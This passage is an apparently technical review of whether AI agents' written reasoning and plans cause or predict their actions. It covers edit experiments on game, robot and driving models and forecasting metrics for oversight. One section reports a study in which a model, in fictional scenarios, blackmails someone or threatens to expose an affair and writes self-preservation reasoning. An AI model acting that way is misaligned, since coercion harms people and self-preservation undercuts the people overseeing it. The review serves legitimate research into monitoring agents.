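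A smaller edit also had a large effect. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning at various points and added a sentence saying the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the switches were due to what the sentence said.

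These results probably overstate how much a plan edit would affect a full run. The model had to choose right after the edit, so it couldn't look at the grid again and reject the suggestion. A sentence naming the correct move is also close to an instruction. The transplant is more like replacing a whole plan, since it swaps everything the model has written so far, but that text still concerns a single move.

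Okcu and colleagues also forced the agent to choose a move at up to 80 points in its reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.9% of the decisions where the agent clearly announced its move in the text, its preference had settled before the announcement, with a median lead of 523 tokens (word fragments).

The first half of the reasoning evidently still mattered, because the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. The lead is long partly because an announcement had to be a concluding sentence with no later mention of a different move. The model typically mentioned a possible move much earlier, about 30% of the way through. Adding one sentence could usually overturn even a settled preference.

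### Robots and cars that don't follow their reasoning

Some models that control robots and cars write reasoning about the camera image before they move. In these models, editing the reasoning often has much less effect.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Some edits inverted one type of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". Each version ran on the same 100 simulated tasks:

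| Reasoning given to the robot | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action choice inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in task success was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points. The gripper commands changed, so the text had some influence. But telling the robot to do the opposite changed them about as often as deleting the reasoning did, and less often than gibberish did. Some of the changes may also have resulted from earlier ones, because a different command leaves the arm in a different position.

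The robot's actions therefore depend on its reasoning but don't follow it. A researcher who only counted changed actions would find this dependence, but a person reading the reasoning would learn little about what the robot was going to do. A plan is a useful guide only if editing it changes the actions in the way the new text describes.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found even less effect in a driving model. The researchers trained the model to describe the scene, analyse it, state a driving decision and then write out a path for the car. When they replaced the decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the model's driving score in simulation fell from 92.38 to 92.17 out of 100. Following the wrong decisions should have made the driving noticeably worse, so this is good evidence that the model mostly ignored them.

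Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, removed the reasoning of four driving models instead. They scored the planned paths from 0 to 10 on unusual scenes such as accidents and road closures:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
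| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |

Wagner and colleagues also made the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models increasingly random until it was nonsense, but the planned paths remained largely sensible. They conclude that the actions depend only weakly on the reasoning.

Yet Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to better reasoning. They trained a second model to predict whether partly written reasoning would turn out correct, and used it to steer Alpamayo's choice of words. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model was unchanged, so the improvement must have come through the text.

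They also report that statements that the car would brake became more than twice as frequent, and that the total reduction in speed after these statements nearly tripled. This is weaker evidence than the collision rate, because repeated statements about the same braking manoeuvre would raise the total even if the car drove exactly as before.

The two findings on Alpamayo 1.5 are compatible. Removing the reasoning can change many individual paths without changing the average driving score, because some paths get better and others get worse. This is especially likely when the reasoning is no better than the driving. Wagner and colleagues had a simple motion model carry out the actions that Alpamayo 1.5 described. Where these differed from Alpamayo's own path, the described actions scored higher only 46% of the time. Removing such reasoning may do little harm on average, while replacing its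 errors with correct statements can still help. Comparing the paths with and without the reasoning would measure more directly how much the driving depends on it.

### Why text matters more to some agents

GPT-OSS-20B chooses its move by continuing its own text, whereas many driving models produce their movements separately from their text. In OneVL, the component that generates the path uses internal states computed before the written reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so editing the text could not change the path. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the Alpamayo models can also bypass the text by attending to the camera images.

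The better explanation for Song and colleagues' result is that the model had other information that was almost sufficient by itself. Its prompt included the car's speed, recent positions and route, from which it could extrapolate the next three seconds. A version trained with neither images nor reasoning scored 92.54, slightly better than the full model. Without the speed, positions and route, the model with images and reasoning scored 79.19. A separate component can't explain the result, because the model wrote its reasoning and its path in one continuous output.

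Training can encourage this shortcut. If copying the car's recent motion already reproduces most of the human driver's path, training does little to make the model use the text. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix this. Song and colleagues rewarded accurate paths and outputs that included reasoning, but the model still relied on the car's recent motion. DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions.

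The grid agent had no comparable shortcut. It received no record of its previous moves. Before reasoning, it gave the move it eventually made a probability of 34%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

A coding agent is like the grid agent in that the same model writes both the plan and the commands. But it can also rely on strong habits, error messages and the code itself, just as the driving model can rely on the car's speed. How much it depends on a written plan could therefore fall anywhere between those two, and may differ from step to step.

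### Format effects and neutral filler

Deleting text changes the format of the context as well as its content, which can make the results misleading. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a Qwen3-8B agent follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time with reasoning turned off and 23.2% of the time with reasoning on. Anything that disrupts the reasoning may therefore push the agent towards speaking, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

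When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of decisions changed. When they used neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed, nearly all towards speaking. They conclude that much of the raw effect comes from the format and that the content has a modest effect, which they estimate from the 12.6-point gap.

This estimate is hard to interpret because the paper describes the filler once as replacing the missing half of the reasoning and once as replacing all of it. If the filler replaced everything, the gap could show that the first half of the real reasoning helped preserve the decision. If it replaced only the missing half, both versions contained the same real reasoning, and the gap would only show that filler is more disruptive than stopping early. The gap also varied across three training runs of the agent with the same reward, at +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points.

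A cleaner test would keep the plan's length and format constant and vary only its content. For the date parser, one group of runs could keep the original four-step plan, another could get a paraphrase, and a third could get four steps of similar length from an unrelated task. If the paraphrase changes the actions as much as the unrelated steps do, the agent is reacting to the plan being edited rather than to its content.

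Where the reasoning is cut also matters. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to read the decision from the model's internal activity. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the classifiers still did little better than one that saw only the conversation, but by the end they were almost perfect. GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move usually settled around halfway. The two methods aren't directly comparable, but a researcher who always cuts at the halfway point could interrupt one agent before it decides and another afterwards.

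### Edits the agent would not have written

An edited plan may have little effect because the edit reads as out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or threaten to expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from another run of the same model. For comparison, they used *resampling*, which meant having the model continue from the same point many times and selecting sentences it generated that expressed the desired idea.

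The inserted sentences had effects close to zero on average, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments with handwritten edits, including many of those described above, may therefore underestimate how much agents depend on their reasoning.

A language model's next word depends on the text in its context and on chance, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whether a person or the model wrote it. The larger effect of resampled sentences must therefore come from what they say or how they say it. They probably refer to details of the situation, and they may also contain more than the intended idea. If the model writes "this could backfire, so I'll email the board instead", it has expressed doubt but also made a new plan, and the larger effect may come from the plan.

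In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan within the next few words in 64.7% of cases, and resampled sentences did so in 67.4%. The difference in final outcomes was much larger, which suggests that the model often returned to its original plan after a handwritten edit.

Resampling would work for plans as well. A researcher could have the agent write its plan for the date parser 200 times from the same point, then select some plans to test first and some to edit first. All of them would be plans the agent might naturally have written. The two groups could differ in other ways, such as the suspected cause of the bug, so the researcher would need to match them on those differences.

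### Agents that repair the edit

An agent can undo an edit by writing the missing idea again. Macar and colleagues measured this by removing a sentence, letting the model continue, and removing the idea again whenever it reappeared. The number of removals needed before the idea stopped reappearing is the sentence's *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four removals, while statements that formed a plan were harder to remove.

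They then compared outcomes in runs where the idea never returned with outcomes when the original sentence was present:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid S_i\text{'s idea never appears}) \;\|\; p(A \mid S_i)\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the sentence, $A$ and $A'$ are the outcomes with and without it, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, with 0 meaning they are identical. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they also required that the sentence's idea not reappear, planning sentences stood out as more important, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003.

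This is some of the most direct evidence that written plans influence what a model does, but the method probably exaggerates the effect. It keeps only the runs in which the idea never returns, and in those runs the model may have been going to do something else anyway. If the removed sentence is "I'll email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair", a run with nothing similar in it is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not the written plan causes the behaviour.

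The same problem would arise with the date parser. If the researcher deletes "write a failing test" and keeps only the runs in which the agent never mentions a test again, few of those runs will contain a test, because agents usually say what they are doing. It would be better to report all the runs, how often the agent restored the step, and whether it did so before or after acting on it.

### When the agent can work the plan out again

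An agent may also take a deleted step without writing it down again. It could get the idea from the bug report, its earlier reasoning or its training. The edit then has no effect on its actions, but that doesn't show that the agent ignored the plan when the step was still in it.

Suppose that reading the plan would, by itself, lead the agent to write a test before editing the parser with probability $u$, and that everything else in its context would lead it to do so with probability $r$. If the two influences are independent, the agent tests first with probability $1 - (1-u)(1-r)$ when the plan contains the step and $r$ when it doesn't. Deleting the step therefore lowers the probability by

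$$u(1 - r)$$

Here are two invented agents that respond equally well to the written step ($u = 0.9$) but differ in how readily they would think of it themselves:

| | Tests first, plan intact | Tests first, step deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks of it ($r = 0.2$) | 92% | 20% | 72 points |
| Usually thinks of it ($r = 0.9$) | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

The written step influences both agents equally, but deleting it makes a large difference only when the agent has no other reason to test first.

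As with instructed plans, a replacement is more informative when it conflicts with the agent's habit. If the second agent tests first in only 30% of runs when its plan puts the edit first, it must be responding to the text. Redundancy may partly explain why replacing the grid agent's reasoning had such a large effect while removing the driving models' reasoning had so little, though the agents differ in many other ways.

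But replacing the plan shows only that a different plan can redirect the agent, not that the original plan made it test first. The agent might normally act from habit and consult its plan only when the two conflict.

A researcher can get closer to an answer by looking at details that the agent is unlikely to reproduce by chance. Suppose the plan says to call the test `test_sept_alias`. If the agent uses that name in nearly every run with the plan intact and almost never when the step is missing, it must be getting the name from the plan, even if it writes a test every time. This shows that the agent looked back at the plan, but not that it relied on the plan for the order of its work.

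Song and colleagues' replacement test had some of this redundancy. It changed the driving decision but left the description and analysis of the scene in place, so the model could have worked out the right decision again from those. That probably isn't the main explanation, because versions of the model that wrote no reasoning drove just as well.

### A plan inside a Sokoban-playing network

Some agents plan without writing anything. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network produces only moves and isn't a language model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the player would later step onto each square and from which direction. They also trained classifiers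 to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square. The predictions usually formed connected routes, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each classifier has a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a prediction such as "the player will never step here". Adding that direction, $w$, to the activity for a square, $g$, makes the network represent the prediction more strongly:

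$$g' = g + w$$

The researchers used levels designed with a short and a long route to the same result. The network normally took the short one. They edited one of the network's three layers to mark the short route as one the player would never use and to point the start of the long route in the right direction. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random edits.

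The edits had an effect in the intended direction, unlike DeepThinkVLA's reasoning. But Bush and colleagues repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show what a single edit would do. The network might have recomputed the short route, much as a language model rewrites a deleted sentence.

In GPT-OSS-20B, Okcu and colleagues found the opposite: adding text changed the model's move more often than editing its internal activity did. Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing the model's internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best, far less often than adding a single sentence. They tried only some of the possible internal edits, so the model could still have a plan in a form they didn't find. If a language-model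 agent has such a plan, it could keep following it after a researcher edits its written plan.

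## Forecasting actions from plans and from past behaviour

A person who approves an agent's plan usually wants to know what the agent is about to do. For that purpose, the plan is useful if it lets them predict the agent's actions better than they could from its past runs, whether or not the plan causes those actions.

### Measuring what a plan adds

To measure whether an agent acts on its stated plans, a researcher needs a forecaster, which may be a person, a language model or a statistical model. The researcher collects runs of the agent and sets some aside. For each run set aside, the forecaster estimates the probability of a particular action, such as writing a test before the first edit. It makes this estimate four times: from the task alone, from the task and the agent's past runs, from the task and the plan, and from all three.

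The past runs should include the plans the agent wrote for them. Without those plans, the forecaster can't learn how often this agent does what it plans, so it has to guess how much to trust the new plan.

Let $q$ be the forecast probability, and let $a$ be 1 if the action occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores are

$$\text{log loss} = -a\log_2 q - (1-a)\log_2(1-q) \qquad \text{Brier score} = (q-a)^2$$

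Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best average score by giving its honest probability. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

If $L$ is the average loss, $T$ the task, $R$ the past runs and $P$ the plan, then the plan's predictive value is

$$V = L(T,R) - L(T,R,P)$$

Comparing forecasts made from the task alone with forecasts made from the task and the plan would be easier, but it would credit the plan with information that an observer familiar with the agent's past behaviour already has.

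An ideal forecaster always gives the correct probability for the information it has. Its average log loss equals the *entropy* of the action, $H$, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. For this forecaster, the plan's predictive value is the *conditional mutual information* between the action $A$ and the plan:

$$I(A;P \mid T,R) = H(A \mid T,R) - H(A \mid T,R,P)$$

This is never negative, because an ideal forecaster would ignore a useless plan. Real forecasters make errors. If $D$ is the average extra loss from those errors, the measured value is

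$$V = I(A;P \mid T,R) + D_{T,R} - D_{T,R,P}$$

A forecaster that misreads plans will make them seem less useful for predicting actions than they are. Plans may seem more useful than they are if the forecaster makes poor use of past runs, because the plans then correct mistakes that a better forecaster would not have made.

### A plan worth 0.014 bits

Suppose an agent writes a test before editing in 30% of its runs. Its plan includes this step in 90% of runs, and the agent carries it out in 32% of those. In the other 10% of runs, the agent still writes a test first 12% of the time.

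Without the plan, the uncertainty about whether the agent will test first is 0.881 bits. With the plan it is

$$0.9 \times H(0.32) + 0.1 \times H(0.12) = 0.9 \times 0.904 + 0.1 \times 0.529 = 0.867$$

The plan is therefore worth only 0.014 bits. Here is the same calculation for three other invented cases:

| | Plan includes the step | Agent does it when planned | Agent does it when not planned | Value of the plan |
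|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 90% | 32% | 12% | 0.014 bits |
| An agent that plans selectively | 30% | 90% | 4% | 0.56 bits |
| An agent that always does the opposite | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| Any agent, "edit the file" | 100% | 100% | – | 0 bits |

In the last row, adherence is perfect, but the plan doesn't help predict what the agent will do because everybody already knew it would edit the file. In the third row, the agent never follows its plan, yet an observer who knows this can predict its behaviour exactly.

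A forecaster that relies on the first agent's plans would do much worse than one that ignores them. If it predicts a 90% chance that the agent will test first when the plan includes that step, and a 10% chance otherwise, its average loss is 2.13 bits. Always predicting a 30% chance gives an average loss of 0.881 bits.

Accuracy can't detect the plan's small value in this example. Whether or not the plan includes the step, the best guess is that the agent won't test first, so the forecaster is right 70% of the time with or without seeing the plan. Even with log loss, a researcher would need about 400 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

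Easily predicted actions cause a related problem. If a forecaster predicts ten actions per run and nine are routine, such as opening the relevant file, it can score above 90% without any information about the particular run. Reporting the gain separately for choices that could plausibly go either way is more informative.

Each study below covers part of the comparison, but none compares all three kinds of forecast for language-model agents: from their plans, from their past runs, and from both together.

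### Predicting answers from explanations

The closest established line of research is on *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour after reading its explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed people a model's answer to a question and its explanation, and asked them to infer how the model would answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

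On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, people who read a model's explanation of one answer correctly predicted its answers to related questions 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. These figures cover only the related questions that the explanation seemed to settle. Like an adherence score, they don't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predicted without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the factually correct answer would have done about that well, not far below the average of 80% with explanations.

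People were also poor at recognizing which explanations would help. Their ratings of an explanation's plausibility had a correlation of about 0.01 with the accuracy of the resulting predictions. If the same is true of plans, an agent is no more likely to follow a plan that looks sensible than one that doesn't.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case that usually differed in one or two details. They made each prediction first without the explanation and then with it. *Normalized simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

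$$NSG = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

These are averages, and some explanations made predictions worse. In 5–15% of cases, all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalized gain of −30%.

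The gain also depended on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

I calculated the last column from the others.

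Explanations helped the weaker forecasters more, partly because these forecasters too often expected the model's answer to change when a small detail of the case changed. They made this mistake in 30–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved that rate. A record of the model's past answers might have done the same, by showing how rarely such details change its answer. The forecasters saw only one past answer, so some of the measured gain could disappear if the baseline included more.

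### Information about the task

A plan can improve a forecast without revealing anything about the agent. If the agent writes in its plan that the date parser's bug is in the table of month names, an observer who didn't know this can now predict that the agent will open that table. Any competent agent's plan would have helped in the same way.

Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was 28–33% with the substitutes and 30–36% with the model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take this difference, which was statistically significant for all five model families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is small, however, and about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

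*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern when GPT-5 mini predicted how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question raised exact matches on another question by 18–24 points. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama 3, and by 18 points on average when it was predicting the other models.

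Explanations written after the answer added only 3–4 points in this experiment. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that for the Qwen models, explanations written for the user were more useful than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. The difference may come from how closely the text relates to the next question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning notes that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which nearly answers the new question of when that office was founded. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on how researchers construct the new questions and on who makes the predictions.

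The same problem arises when a plan ends with the exact command the agent is about to run, so researchers should score forecasts of the next action separately from forecasts of later ones.

Language-model forecasters can also ignore the explanation and do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on samples where the classifier was right half the time, so a forecaster that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, forecasters scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations usually added little. They helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

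Hiding the class names forced the forecasters to use the explanations, but it also meant that the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed which hidden label stood for which class. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and oversampling the classifier's errors. The equivalent of that oversampling for agents would be to oversample runs in which the agent departs from its usual routine, which are hard to predict from past behaviour.

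A researcher could separate a plan's information about the task from its information about the agent by giving the forecaster a plan that a different agent wrote for the same task. If this plan improves the forecast as much as the agent's own plan does, the benefit comes from learning about the task.

### Models as forecasters of themselves

A plan is also an agent's forecast of its own behaviour, so it helps to know how well models predict themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "what would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they had not yet answered. Before special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, which is the simplest forecast from past behaviour.

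Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. A trained Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose no higher than about 35%. Binder and colleagues conclude that models have access to information about themselves that their observed behaviour doesn't reveal.

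That advantage didn't extend to every kind of behaviour. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer when challenged slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). The models also failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline when the response was long, for example when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by internally simulating its answer, which would work for a single word but not for a whole review. An agent's run is longer still and depends on results the agent hasn't seen, so internal simulation is unlikely to work for plans.

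Researchers disagree about what such results imply about introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. These findings are a reason for forecasting studies to include a forecaster that sees only the task.

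Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closest to comparing what a model says it will do with its past behaviour. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and how this rate varied between situations. They then compared several ways of predicting the variation:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
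|---|---|
| The model's description of what it would do | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, seeing those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models in the same situations | 0.53 |

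The models' descriptions of themselves were almost no help in predicting their actions, and another model made better use of the records of their past behaviour than they did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

The figure of 0.53 does not fairly compare past behaviour with self-knowledge, because the other models' results came from the situations being predicted, while each model's own record came from different situations. It does show that other agents' behaviour can provide a strong baseline. An observer who has seen three other agents fix the same bug may learn little from the fourth agent's plan.

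Blandfort and Pawar also measured how much self-prediction adds once the forecaster knows how other models behave, which is close to the definition of predictive value above. The models' descriptions added nothing detectable (partial correlation 0.04, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions made after seeing the exact questions added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20).

Plans may predict actions better than these models' descriptions of their general tendencies did, because an agent writes a plan for a specific task and can refer back to it later. The test with the exact questions is closer to planning, but on the agent tasks it showed the model only the opening situation.

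### Forecasting from the actions so far

An observer can also update a forecast during a run. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 places. They then trained models to predict the destination. Predictions based on how often a pedestrian had visited each place were right 12.3% of the time. Given half of the current walk, the researchers' model was right 36.3% of the time.

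These pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, so their first steps reveal more than a coding agent's first few commands might. Even so, a plan that seems informative at the start of a run may add little by the tenth action, when the log already shows which approach the agent has taken.

The study also shows how much information a weak forecaster can miss. In a test where the pedestrians had unfamiliar beliefs about which places were open, three forecasters saw half of each walk:

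| Forecaster | Correct destination |
|---|---|
| Current walk only | 25.8% |
| Current walk and past walks | 26.3% |
| Current walk and past walks, trained to infer preferences and beliefs first | 34.4% |

Past walks can help a forecaster, even though the first two rows show almost no benefit from them. The third forecaster had the same information as the second when it made its predictions, but training had made it better at using that information. A plan that doesn't improve one forecaster's predictions could likewise improve another's, so a result of zero needs to be checked with a stronger forecaster.

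In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) found that the internal plans of agents built to plan explicitly were significantly more informative for forecasting actions than the neuron activations of other types of agent. Such a plan is part of the computation that selects the action. A language-model agent's written plan is not guaranteed to be, so it may be much less informative.

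### Run-to-run variation as a limit

Even a perfect forecaster can't always predict choices that vary at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A forecaster that always knew the most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual explanations produced a gain of about 35% for each, so randomness explains less than half of the gap between 35% and 100%.

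Agents probably face a lower limit, because an early random choice changes everything that follows. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, describe several ways to measure how much an agent's runs differ. *Action-set consistency* is the share of action types that two runs have in common, out of all the types that appear in either. *Action-edit consistency* also takes account of order:

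$$AEC = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer run}}$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one run is the six-action date parser log and another is the same log without the early edit. Both contain the same four types of action, so action-set consistency is 1. They differ by one deletion, so action-edit consistency is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Here, only action-edit consistency reflects the difference between editing first and testing first.

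Bouchard and Chauhan used these scores to predict whether a run would succeed, and agreement between repeated runs was often the best predictor they tried. Researchers could use the same repeated runs to measure how predictable an agent's actions are.

For a single task, repeated runs can measure how much a plan helps predict an action, without a forecaster. To measure the total uncertainty about the action, the researcher runs the agent many times from the start. To measure the uncertainty that remains once the plan is known, they restart the agent many times from just after each plan. If the 30% agent above behaved that way on one task, the first figure would be 0.881 bits and the second 0.867 bits. No forecaster using that task and plan could average below 0.867 bits, however well it understood the agent. The researcher needs many runs because chance differences between small samples make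 a useless plan look slightly informative.

### Habits and intentions in people

Psychologists have long compared past behaviour and stated intentions as predictors of what people do. In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (1998), Ouellette and Wood combined the results of many earlier studies. They found that past behaviour was the better predictor of things people do often in stable circumstances, such as wearing a seat belt, while intentions better predicted things people do rarely or in changing circumstances.

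Agents may show a similar division between routine and unfamiliar situations. If a coding agent has fixed a hundred ordinary bugs, its record probably predicts the next fix well. That record may be a poor guide when the agent gets new tools, an unfamiliar type of task or an updated model, and a plan could help most in these cases. An average over mostly routine tasks would hide this difference, so researchers should report the plan's predictive value separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

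Predicting an agent's actions from its plans or its past behaviour does not show what causes those actions. GPT-OSS-20B usually settled on a move before announcing it, so the announcement could predict the move perfectly without having influenced it. A plan could likewise be a by-product of a decision the agent has already made.

To test whether intentions affect behaviour, psychologists run experiments that try to change people's intentions. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 of these experiments in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). On average, the interventions shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Changing what people intend therefore seems to change what they do, but by much less. Even the 0.36 figure may overstate the effect of intentions, because a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how.

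Researchers can change an agent's plan while keeping everything else the same, then use a forecaster to interpret the result. For the agent in the earlier table that plans selectively, a forecaster that has learned its habits from ordinary runs has an average loss of 0.32 bits. Suppose a researcher then assigns the plans at random, half with the test-first step and half without. If the agent follows the assigned plans as closely as it followed its own, the loss stays low, at about 0.36 bits. If it ignores them and tests first in 30% of runs regardless, the loss rises to 1.89 bits, because the plan no longer reflects whatever had been driving both the plan and the actions.
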